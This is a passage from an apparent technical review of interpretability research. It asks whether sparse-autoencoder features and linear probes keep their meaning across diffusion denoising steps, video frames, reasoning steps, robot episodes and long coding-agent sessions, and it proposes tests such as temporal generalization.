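Handoffs during denoising are better documented. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary of 10,240 features on four blocks of the image generator SDXL, across all 50 of its denoising steps. To find the features for a concept, they generated images from pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept and picked the features whose share of total activity differed most.

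A concept's top five features changed during denoising. In the earliest of the four blocks, their overlap with the top five at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and the overlap also fell in the other three blocks. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, the leading features in the earliest block weakened while those in the last block grew stronger.

Part of this is a shift in activity between blocks of the network, since the fading and growing features belong to different blocks. The selection of features also varies for reasons unrelated to time. When Lei and Yao reselected the top ten features for eight concepts using different random seeds, the overlap was only 0.525. It was 0.735 when they kept the seeds and shifted the range of steps. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the top five, but they suggest that some of the turnover is due to chance.

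The evidence on whether each feature keeps its meaning is indirect. One feature is active on horses, cats and dogs and follows the animal's body across species and poses, which suggests a stable label such as "four-legged animal". But Lei and Yao don't compare what it responds to at early and late generation steps.

They also suppressed selected features during generation. Of 139 images that had triggered a nudity detector, only one still did afterwards. The features clearly mattered at some point, but not necessarily at every step. Erasing a horse sometimes produced a different object with the horse's shape, because the early steps fix the rough layout, which tends to persist. An intervention could therefore succeed through its effect at a few decisive steps.

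Steering has the same limitation. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a feature that matches a description such as "red dress" and add its direction at every denoising step within the chosen part of the image. They even apply dictionaries trained on a one-step generator to its multi-step teacher model. This method assumes that the direction has a useful effect throughout, but the finished image shows only the combined effect of all the steps. Adding the direction during only the early, middle or late steps, at the same relative strength, would show whether it does the same thing at each stage.

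### Following a feature or dating a change

The earlier *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) doesn't assume a shared dictionary and trains a separate SAE for each time step it studies. Feature 7 at one step therefore has no connection with feature 7 at the next, and the dictionaries must be matched before anyone can check whether a feature has kept its meaning. A single dictionary lets researchers follow a feature across steps, but it shows less clearly when something new appeared, because much of each activation carries over from the step before.

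Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, try to get both. They sample Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during denoising and fit a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one. The unpredicted remainder, or residual, is

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_i is the activation at point i, and W_i and b_i are the fitted matrix and constant. They then train one SAE on the first activation and the five residuals together. For example, take an activation with a single entry and a prediction of 0.9 times the previous value:

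| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Prediction | – | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Something enters at point 2 and then slowly fades. It appears at three points in the raw activations but only at point 2 in the residuals, so a feature that represents it can be specific to that moment.

The SAE gives each feature one value for the entire sequence at a given location in the image. Its decoder supplies a separate direction for each point:

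φ_i = W_i φ_{i−1} + u_i

Here φ_i is the feature's direction at point i, and u_i is the part the prediction doesn't explain. The formula leaves out some rescaling. In a standard dictionary, by contrast, a feature has the same direction everywhere.

Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features indicate when a change happens by switching the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four switching points. They then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the switching point from the differences in feature values between runs with and without the switch. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

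| Design | Can follow a feature across steps | Switch located, all features | Switch located, five features | Variance of activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residualized SAE | Yes | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Same design on raw activations | Yes | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| One dictionary applied to each step | Yes | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| Separate SAE for each step, on residuals | No | 63% | 42% | 44% |

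The separate SAEs locate the switch best because each of their features belongs to one step, so an active feature identifies the step. With only the five most informative features, the residualized SAE does about as well, and it can still follow a feature from the first step to the last. However, it reconstructs the raw activations less accurately than the other two designs that can follow features across steps.

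The result held in a diffusion transformer, where the residualized SAE was compared with a dictionary whose encoder receives the step number, modelled on *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues). With five features and three possible switching points, the residualized SAE was right 62% of the time and the other dictionary 54%.

However, the residualized SAE assumes that a feature keeps its identity and doesn't test this. The decoder joins six directions into one feature. Each feature has a single value for the whole sequence, so it can't be active at one step and inactive at another, and the SAE can't show a handoff between features. One late feature is most active on images of necklaces on display busts, but this doesn't show whether its early and late directions represent the same thing. Yeung and colleagues leave the features' meaning and causal role open.

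### Flicker between video frames

In video, the main finding is that features switch on and off too often. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained TopK SAEs on clips from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. Most of their results are for DINOv2, an image model that they applied to 16 frames of each clip. DINOv2 divides each frame into 256 patches, and the SAE keeps the 64 strongest of its 6,144 features for each patch.

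The measure of steadiness was lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's value in one frame and its value in the next. It is near 1 if the value changes smoothly and near 0 if values in consecutive frames are unrelated. The average was 0.435 for the raw activations and 0.277 for the SAE features, or 36% lower.

Dokme and Vishwanath blame the selection of the strongest features. The effect is like the flicker around a fixed threshold described earlier, but here the threshold depends on the competing features. If a feature for a hand scores 0.51, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.48 in four successive frames, and the other feature competing for the 64th and last place always scores 0.50, the hand feature is on, off, on and off.

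They tried to repair this in two ways. One was to smooth the features after training, either with a running average or by choosing the top features again from those active in the current and previous frames. The other was contrastive training, which adds a penalty for each patch p in frame t:

−log [exp(s_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)]

where s_j is the cosine similarity between the patch's feature values and those of patch j in the next frame, and τ sets how sharply the penalty distinguishes between patches. The penalty is small when the patch resembles itself in the next frame more than it resembles other patches. Some versions also had Matryoshka grouping, which requires a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations reasonably well alone. To check how much useful information remained, they had a linear classifier identify the action in each clip.

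| Method | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance explained | Actions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.435 | – | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.277 | 45% | 19.1% |
| Running average, 30% weight on current frame | 0.280 | – | 7.1% |
| Running average, 50% weight on current frame | 0.210 | – | 7.8% |
| Choosing again from two frames | 0.150 | – | 8.2% |
| Contrastive training | 0.299 | 32% | 20.2% |
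| Contrastive training with grouping | 0.360 | 33% | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for steadiness | 0.462 | 28% | 20.0% |

Smoothing at best barely improved steadiness, and it destroyed much of the information about actions. Two of the three smoothed versions were less steady than the original, which is odd because averaging normally makes neighbouring values more alike. Contrastive training alone recovered only a small part of what was lost. With grouping and suitable settings, it exceeded the raw activations, but reconstruction got worse. Contrastive training also assumes that a patch shows the same thing from one frame to the next, which is reasonable for a fixed camera but much less so for a moving one.

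These results measure how steadily features activate, not whether they keep the same meaning. A feature could activate steadily throughout a clip and still stand for a hand at the start and a cup at the end. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the same picture produces the same feature values wherever it appears in the clip, and earlier frames can't change what the features mean. The flicker must therefore come from changes in the picture and from how the SAE selects features.

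### A digit that moves across the screen

A dictionary can also produce handoffs between features when there is no network to interpret. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, trained SAEs directly on images and showed them a handwritten digit moving across the frame. The ten most active features changed rapidly from frame to frame in the standard SAE but stayed largely the same in their own design.

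The difference lies in how a dictionary represents position. In a standard SAE, each feature is a fixed pattern for the whole image. If an image has three pixels and a dot moves from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), the two patterns have nothing in common, so the SAE needs one feature for a dot on the left and another for a dot in the middle. The alternative design gives each feature a small pattern and a map of where that pattern appears:

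image ≈ Σ_c D_c ∗ z_c

where D_c is the pattern for feature c, z_c is its map, and ∗ (convolution) places a copy of the pattern wherever the map is active. When the dot moves, the same feature stays active and only its map changes. Tolooshams and colleagues got this stability without training on sequences, since they treated every frame as a separate image.

The standard SAE's features keep their meaning here, but someone who labelled the "dot on the left" feature simply "dot" would lose track of the dot when it moved. A handoff from one feature to another in a video model may therefore reflect the dictionary's design rather than a change in how the model represents the object. Tolooshams and colleagues tested their design mainly on images, with a smaller test on artificial time series. It needs more computation and memory than a standard SAE.

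### Features that need more than one frame

Some features could depend on time because they represent movement. This is hard to establish because a ball moving left also passes through a series of positions, and features for those positions would produce much the same pattern of activity. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, solve this problem with artificial videos of a white ball on a grey background. They call a feature static if its value depends only on the ball's position in the current frame.

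The ball's starting point is random and can lie well outside the picture. The range is wide enough that every visible position is equally likely in every frame, however the ball moves. A static feature therefore has the same average value μ in each frame. For each video, Li and colleagues compute the covariance between the feature's value z_t and a property of the motion m_t, such as speed:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (z_t − z̄)(m_t − m̄)

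where T is the number of frames and the bars mark averages over the video. Because the deviations m_t − m̄ add up to zero, the term with z̄ vanishes. For a static feature, the average of C over starting positions is then

(μ/T) Σ_t (m_t − m̄) = 0

If the average over many videos is clearly different from zero, then, barring statistical error, the feature isn't static. The test can miss features that depend on time.

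Li and colleagues applied it to 3,000 videos of 16 frames each. They used SAEs with a penalty on total activity instead of TopK selection, because of the flicker that Dokme and Vishwanath had found.

| Model | Individual entries of the activation vector flagged | SAE features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 707 of 768 | 109 of 6,144 |
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 | 172 of 6,144 |
| V-JEPA2 | 294 of 1,024 | 62 of 8,192 |
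| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 | 13 of 6,144 |
| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 0 of 6,144 |

The zeros for DINOv2 match the theory's prediction for a model that processes one frame at a time. The low counts for SAE features are less informative, because most of those features never respond to a white ball.

It is less clear that the models rely on the flagged features. When Li and colleagues erased them, the fine-tuned VideoMAE's accuracy at recognising actions fell from 62.9% to 57.2%. Erasing features that showed no sign of depending on motion lowered it only to 60.2%. V-JEPA2's accuracy fell less without the flagged features (from 68.1% to 57.8%) than without the others (to 54.0%). In TimeSformer, erasing either set had nearly the same effect.

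A feature for "moving left" depends on several frames, but it can keep that meaning throughout a clip, so being flagged is not evidence of meaning drift. Drift could still cause a flag, because a feature that responded differently to the same ball position early and late in a clip would not be static either. The test can't distinguish these cases, and Li and colleagues point out that it also doesn't identify which aspect of motion a feature represents.

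None of these video studies directly shows that a feature's meaning changes between frames. Testing this would require a model that processes frames together, such as VideoMAE, and clips in which people have marked whether an object is present in each frame. Researchers could then compare how often the object is present when its feature is active in the first quarter of the clips and in the last quarter, with the object equally common in both. DINOv2 would be a useful control because it processes each frame separately, so any difference there must come from the images themselves and not from information carried over from earlier frames.

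There is even less evidence for video generators, which have both frames and denoising steps. According to *EraseSAE* (2026), which uses SAEs to remove concepts from generated videos, no earlier work had applied SAEs to text-to-video diffusion models.

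## What is known about agents, robots and long chains of reasoning?

Reasoning models, agents and robots work in steps, so researchers can look for a concept at many points in one run. They can fit one probe and apply it at every step, or fit a separate probe for each step. Separate probes can show that the information is present at each step, but not that any single feature keeps its meaning across steps. Studies of long runs have mostly fitted separate probes, or used one fixed readout and reported only its average over the whole run.

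### Step numbers in written reasoning

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from GSM8K in numbered steps. They recorded the activation just before each "Step" marker and just before the final answer. For each step number and layer, they fitted a linear probe to tell that point from the others.

The probe for step 1 was over 99% accurate at every layer, which is unsurprising because the token before "Step 1" comes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Later steps could be decoded accurately only deeper in the network. For step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at layer 0, depending on the version, and passed 90% only after layer 6.

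The probes also worked on other material. The table gives their accuracy at the best layer for harder mathematics (MATH-500), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and GSM8K solutions in whatever format the model chose:

| Probe for | MATH-500 | MMLU | GSM8K, free format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Step 2 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Step 3 | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| Step 4 | 91% | 92% | 84% |
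| Step 5 | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Final answer | 99% | 98% | 92% |

Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 59% accuracy. In the free format, the model wrote "Step" markers in 64.5% of its solutions, but the probes did about as well on solutions without them. The probes also transferred between the three versions of the model, usually with over 90% accuracy, even though the median solution had four steps in one version and six in another. Sun and colleagues conclude that the directions track progress through the reasoning, but a count of the steps taken would explain the transfer at least as well.

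They did not test whether a probe's reading keeps its meaning from one step to another. Each probe detects a single step number. It gets input from every step because it has to distinguish that step from the others, but the concept is present at only one step, so its early and late meanings can't be compared.

The result matters more for probes that read something else. If m_k is the average activation before step k and u is the remainder, a fixed probe gives

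score = w · m_k + w · u + b

The first term can change from step to step even when the concept does not. For example, let b be 0 and let w · u be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If w · m_k is 0 at step 1 and 3 at step 5, the scores are 1 and −1 at step 1 but 4 and 2 at step 5. With a cut-off at zero, the probe would classify every statement as true at step 5. Both scores have risen by the same amount, so moving the cut-off to 3 fixes the error. No one has yet measured whether real probes shift this way between reasoning steps.

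Sun and colleagues also tried to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Averaged over layers, AUROC was 0.63 for predictors that used the change between the first two steps and 0.83 for predictors that used the change between the last steps. Because these were separate predictors, the difference suggests that information about correctness appears late, not that a direction changed its meaning.

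The best late predictor transferred badly. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on free-format GSM8K. Predicting correctness evidently depends much more on the setting than predicting the step number does.

Their steering method pushed stray activations back towards the average for correct solutions at the same step, which raised accuracy on six-step problems from 75.4% to 83.0%. Because the target changed at each step, this result doesn't show whether one fixed direction would have the same effect throughout.

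### A new success probe at every step

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) asked whether one could tell from an agent's activations, at each step, that it was on course to succeed. The agent was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B acting in two text-based simulations, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks).

A run has only one final result, so they first had to label the individual steps. They let the agent continue several times from each step and took the average final reward, r_t. They then used conformal prediction, which compares a new value with reference values and limits the rate of labelling errors. For n_s successful and n_f failing reference steps,

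p_s = (successful steps with reward at most r_t + 1) / (n_s + 1)

p_f = (failing steps with reward at least r_t + 1) / (n_f + 1)

where the 1 is added to the count of steps, not to the reward. A step counts as successful if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and as failing in the opposite case. Suppose there are 99 reference steps of each kind, and r_t is 0.8. If 40 successful steps have a reward of at most 0.8 and two failing steps have at least 0.8, then p_s = 0.41 and p_f = 0.03, so the step is successful. Steps that resemble both groups, or neither, get no label.

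Kaur and colleagues then fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and each step from 2 to 10. On familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, accuracy in the four layers they report was between 83% and 100%. On unfamiliar tasks, it fell from 100% at step 2 to 75% at steps 8 and 9. In ALFWorld, it ranged from 60% to 95%. The test sets were probably small, since every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is what a test set of 20 examples would produce.

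The study describes the probes as finding consistent directions for success, but it never compares the directions across steps. The directions at steps 2 and 10, for example, could be nearly opposite, like the truth directions that Yang and colleagues found in honest and lying runs. Each step's own probe would still work well, but the probe from step 2 would give reversed readings at step 10.

Applying each of the nine probes at all nine steps would be more informative than measuring the angles between them, and it would need no new agent runs. The angles wouldn't settle the question because, with thousands of entries per activation and few examples, many directions separate the groups, so two probes can differ by chance.

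Kaur and colleagues steered the agent towards success only once per run, at step 3, and improved accuracy by 1.1%. Whether the same direction would have helped at step 9 is unknown.

### One probe for the failing step

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues did use a single probe for all steps. They wanted to find the decisive mistake, meaning the earliest one that caused a team of agents to fail. They gave transcripts of failed runs to seven small open models and recorded the activation at the end of each step. They then pooled the steps from all training transcripts and fitted one linear probe to separate decisive mistakes from all other steps. In a new transcript, they predicted that the step with the highest score was the decisive mistake.

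| Transcripts | Average length | Probe correct | Best prompting method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated automatically | 9 steps | 37% to 48% | 11% to 24% |
| Written by hand | 29 steps | 18% to 29% | 4% to 18% |

The ranges cover the seven models. Larger commercial models did better than these probes when simply asked, with up to 52% and 39% correct.

Choosing the step with the highest score assumes that scores are comparable across steps. The probe's success suggests that they are, to some extent. But Zheng and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for early and late mistakes, so the probe could work well on one kind and badly on the other. Accuracy is lower on long transcripts, but these have about three times as many steps to choose from, so the lower accuracy isn't evidence of drift.

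Position could also explain some of the probe's success. If decisive mistakes tend to occur early, a probe can do well partly by reading the step number, which Sun and colleagues found easy to read. Zheng and colleagues compare the probe with prompting and their own intervention, but not with a guess based on position alone.

Finally, the activations come from a model that reads the transcript, not from the agents that made the mistakes, so even a perfectly stable probe would not establish how those agents' features behave.

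### Robot features in different phases

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its episodes have phases, such as approaching an object, grasping it and letting go, so a feature could plausibly serve a different purpose in each.

Some descriptions of robot features cover only their activity. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) summarises a feature's activation by how many episodes it appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it activates. These four measures could stay the same even if the feature's meaning changed.

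Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features tied to events. They trained SAEs on two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. They identified key moments from the path of the robot's arm and grouped similar ones within each task. A feature scored highly if its activity rose, fell or briefly peaked around these moments.

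In OpenVLA, removing one of the five highest-scoring features lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing one of the features most active around the events lowered it only to 63.8%, and removing random features had no clear effect. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helped to identify the features that affect success.

The same few OpenVLA features scored highly at many different events. Each could still have a single purpose, since a feature for "the gripper is changing state" would score highly at both a grasp and a release. Removing a feature chosen for one task did about as much harm on another task (17.3 percentage points) as on its own (17.8). Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features take part in movements common to several tasks. They labelled the events but not the features, so they can't say what a feature indicates at each event.

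They also removed a feature at different times, in the part of π0.5 that produces movements. They used 12 tasks, with starting positions from which the robot normally succeeded:

| Feature removed | When | Success |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | Last 10 steps | 83.9% |
| High-scoring | Last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| High-scoring | An earlier 30 steps | 58.3% |
| High-scoring | Whole episode | 16.7% |
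| Random | Last 30 steps | 91.7% |

The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. On one task, success was 0% after the earlier removal and 47% after the later one, while on another it was 80% and 40%, respectively. But these results don't show that a feature's effect changed. The researchers chose the earlier period because the feature was especially active then, so removing it changed the activations more. An early disturbance also has more time to grow. A fairer test would shift the activations by the same amount along the feature's direction during approach and grasp, then compare the arm's immediate movements.

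A feature's effect can depend on the task. Amplifying one π0.5 feature by half made the robot lift a bowl about 0.9 cm higher when the instruction was to put it on the stove. With an unrelated instruction, the same change didn't raise the bowl higher than usual. However, this result compares separate episodes, not phases within one episode.

### Named robot features and failure

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing meaning in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They listed concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and the simulator recorded when each was true. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true in at least 90% of the feature's firings, and the name had to pass the same test on new episodes. This is the indication test, with labels that don't depend on the network.

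Many feature names passed the test, which is good evidence that features can keep their meaning from one episode to another. The test is weaker evidence that they keep it from one phase of an episode to the next, because it pools whole episodes. Suppose a feature fires 900 times during approach, always correctly, and 100 times during release, always wrongly. It is correct in 90% of its firings and keeps its name, although it is useless during release. The rule also tends to exclude features that change their meaning, since no single concept would fit enough of their firings. The named features are therefore a poor sample for estimating how common drift is.

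Ahmed and colleagues held a named feature in OpenVLA at a high value throughout an episode. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. The effect was steady over time, but an arm that keeps moving in one direction doesn't go through the normal phases of a task.

In π0.5, the same procedure moved the arm the wrong way. Activating a feature named for movement along +x, which it correctly predicted, reduced the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%. A reversed effect late in an episode is therefore evidence of drift only if researchers know the effect was normal earlier.

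Ahmed and colleagues also used the named features to detect failures. For each feature, their detector records whether it is active, how much of the time it has recently been active and how often it switches on or off. A linear formula combines these into a failure score. On simulated π0.5 tasks, the detector's AUROC was 0.991, against 0.988 for a detector that used the full activations, and false alarms fell from 6% to 3% of successful episodes. On a physical robot, the main version did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks.

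Much of the useful signal was in when features were active. Removing each feature's history lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13 on two groups of OpenVLA tasks. A "bowl grasped" feature that stays inactive for too long can reveal a failure because its meaning hasn't changed.

On the physical robot, features for holding a lid fired briefly in some attempts where the hand never grasped it. The features may indicate something different when an attempt goes wrong, or they may occasionally fire by mistake. Comparing how often they are right in successful and failed attempts, phase by phase, would help distinguish these explanations.

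### Coding sessions of thousands of steps

The runs in these studies are short compared with those of a coding agent, which may work for hours. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding-agent sessions, mostly software work, and studied one session of 9,643 agent steps in detail. Their evidence is about behaviour, not features.

At 12 points in this session, they copied the conversation, asked the copy a question such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. The question therefore couldn't affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of similar length and structure. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (no longer like the default assistant) to 3 (fully like it), and the measure of drift was

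gap = average score after filler − average score after the session

On five questions about coding and the model's view of itself as a coder, the gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models. In one case, the model claimed no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session. The change often appeared at the first point tested and didn't grow steadily. Most of the models read a session that a Claude model had produced, so their results reflect the effect of another model's transcript.

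The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165. When judges from five model families scored the answers, they disagreed about whether the average gap was positive or negative, though they agreed more on which models changed most. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the models seem to respond to this kind of text in general, not to the history of a particular session.

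Long sessions often exceed the amount of text a model can process, so the software compacts the context by replacing earlier messages with a summary. This didn't reliably restore the model's usual manner. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the margin Ding and colleagues had set in advance for no meaningful change.

None of this shows what happened inside the models. A model may answer differently because features with stable meanings have become more or less active, as happens along the Assistant Axis. Ding and colleagues steered along one internal axis, but this didn't reproduce the change in scores.

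### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly shows a feature changing its meaning during a long agent run, and none rules it out. A direct test has to apply the same readout at several points, establish whether the concept is present at each, and report the results for each separately.

| Study | Readout | Same readout at several points? | Meaning compared between points? |
|---|---|---|---|
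| Sun and colleagues | One probe per step number | Yes | No, the concept is the step number |
| Kaur and colleagues | New probe for each step | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | One probe for all steps | Yes | No, results pooled |
| Jin and colleagues | Fixed SAE features | Yes | No, only the effect on success |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Fixed SAE features with names | Yes | No, results pooled |

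Coding agents would suit such a test because their logs record many facts. Researchers could take an open model, fit a probe for "the last test run passed" on short sessions, freeze it, and then apply it in long sessions around steps 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000, using equal numbers of passed and failed runs at each point. If a high score meant "passed" at step 10 but "failed" at step 5,000, the probe's meaning would have drifted.

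If the frozen probe fell to chance instead, fitting a new probe at that point would show whether the information was still there. Steering copies of the session at the same relative strength each time would test whether the direction's effect had also changed.

Compaction, which shortens the text in the model's context while the session continues, would help to identify the cause. Researchers could read the probe just before and just after it. If a reversed reading returned to normal, the removed text was probably responsible. If it stayed reversed, either the summary preserved whatever caused the change or the recent messages were enough to sustain it.

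## How can a change of meaning be detected?

A feature can be right much less often late in a long session than early on, even if nothing about the feature has changed, because how often it is right also depends on how common the concept is. Comparing the two rates is the obvious check, but a drop doesn't by itself show that the feature's meaning has changed.

### The base-rate trap

Suppose a probe for "the agent is about to delete a file" gives a positive reading in 90% of the cases where this is true (its sensitivity) and in 1% of the cases where it is false. Deletions are common early in the session and rare later:

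| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Steps before a deletion | 1,000 (10%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Correct positive readings | 900 | 9 |
| False positive readings | 90 | about 100 |
| Share of positive readings that are correct | 91% | 8% |

The last row, the probe's precision, falls about as far as it did for the payment feature, from 0.90 to 0.10. Yet the probe responds to each kind of step exactly as before. Bayes' rule separates the two cases:

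odds after a positive reading = odds before it × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

For the deletion probe, the ratio in brackets is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 at both stages, and only the odds before the reading change. For the payment feature, the ratio falls from 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. Because the ratio is now below 1, a positive reading has become evidence against the concept.

Researchers should therefore compare this ratio between stages, or test the probe on equal numbers of true and false cases at each stage. The cases also have to be equally hard. If early deletions are plain commands and later ones are inside long scripts, sensitivity may fall only because the later ones are harder to detect.

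### Reference questions on copies of a session

Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the model the same balanced questions at several points in a conversation. The procedure works for any model whose activations can be recorded. Researchers can save the session at, say, steps 10, 100 and 1,000. At each point, for each possible answer to each question, they make a fresh copy of the session, add the question and answer, read the fixed probe, and discard the copy. This gives a score for every true and false answer at every point, which they can summarise as a margin or an AUROC.

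Looking at the true and false answers separately also helps. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers moved somewhat towards "false", and their order changed. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off would not separate these two changes.

Some of the questions should be about the session's own subject, since generic ones did not reveal the reversal. Their correct answers must also stay the same during the session, unless a log records the current answer. "Is this project written in Python?" usually qualifies, but "Did the last test run pass?" can be used only with such a log.

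Asking a model a question to measure its state can also change that state. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that simple instructions to judge correctness significantly affect both the geometry of truth probes and how well they generalise. The wording around a question therefore has to be the same each time it is asked, or a change of prompt will look like a change over time.

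Ending every conversation with the same request can make probe readings easier to compare. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on short scripted conversations that ended in a true or false statement. The probes generalised very poorly to longer conversations in which the statement came earlier. Generalisation improved greatly when every conversation ended with the same request to check it for lies. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less.

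Part of the original failure therefore came from reading the activations after different kinds of text. But the content of the request also mattered, since the request about lies worked better. As a control, researchers can repeat their readings after a neutral request. If the same change over time appears in both versions, the reference question probably didn't cause it.

### Training and testing at every time

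If a fixed probe fails late in a session, the information may have disappeared or moved to another direction. To find out, researchers can train a separate probe at each point and test every probe at every point. This requires labelled examples from many runs at each point. A few neuroscience studies had already used this method when *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) set it out for the field and called it temporal generalization.

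In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different, while sensors recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Classifiers could distinguish the two cases between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound. But each classifier worked only near the time it was trained on, so the brain represented the difference through a succession of distinct patterns. Another response to unexpected sounds had a stable pattern, and a single classifier worked for much longer.

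In an invented example with a coding agent, researchers train a probe for "the last test run passed" at each of three steps. Let d_t be the unit vector that separates passed from failed runs at step t. The activation is d_t after a pass and −d_t after a failure, plus noise. As in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the gap between a probe's average scores for passes and failures depends on the angle between the probe's direction and the current d_t. The gap is 2 if the direction has stayed the same, 0 if it has turned by 90° and −2 if it has reversed. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.1 in every direction, these gaps give AUROCs of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10.

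| Code | Probe trained at | Tested at step 10 | Tested at step 100 | Tested at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Step 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Step 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Step 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rotated | Step 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Step 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| | Step 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reversed | Step 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| | Step 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
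| | Step 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The probe from step 10 soon stops indicating anything in the rotated code, although the information is always present, and it ends up indicating the opposite in the reversed code. Every probe scores 0.90 at its own step in all three codes, so fitting a new probe at each step and testing it only there, as Kaur and colleagues did, can't distinguish the codes.

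King and Dehaene recommend AUROC over accuracy, because a shift in all the scores can put every case on the same side of the cut-off. They also insist on testing with held-out data. For agents, this means holding out whole runs, since steps 10 and 100 of one run share much of their text.

Even a carefully made table can look irregular when no direction has changed. Training a probe on clear data and testing it on noisy data tends to give better results than the reverse, so the table can be lopsided. Differences in timing also blur the pattern, because one agent's hundredth step may correspond to another's fortieth. It may be better to line runs up by events, such as test runs, than by step number.

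The angle between two probes is a poor substitute for the table. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers under different personas. The probes' directions were only weakly aligned, but the probes transferred between personas better than the similarity of the personas' preferences would explain.

Researchers have also applied the method across a network's layers instead of across time. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports that some probes trained on late layers to detect Greek syntax scored below chance on early ones. This shows that below-chance transfer occurs in language models, but it doesn't show that this happens between two points in a text.

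### How position can imitate a reversal

A probe can seem to reverse because of where the cases fall in a conversation. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on separate questions to detect when a model lacks the information to answer. They then built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one requirement at a time, and tested whether the frozen probes could tell when the model had heard enough. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the frozen probes' AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93.

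This looks like a rotated or reversed code. However, most conversations begin with too little information and end with enough, so position alone scored 0.934. An invented example shows how position can also push a good probe below chance. A high score here means "incomplete":

| | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cases | 9, each scoring 1 | 1, scoring 4 |
| Complete cases | 1, scoring 0 | 9, each scoring 3 |

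Within each turn, the probe scores every incomplete case above every complete one, so its AUROC is 1. But every score is 3 points higher at turn 5. Pooling the two turns gives 100 pairs of one incomplete and one complete case, and the incomplete case scores higher in only 19 of them, so the pooled AUROC is 0.19.

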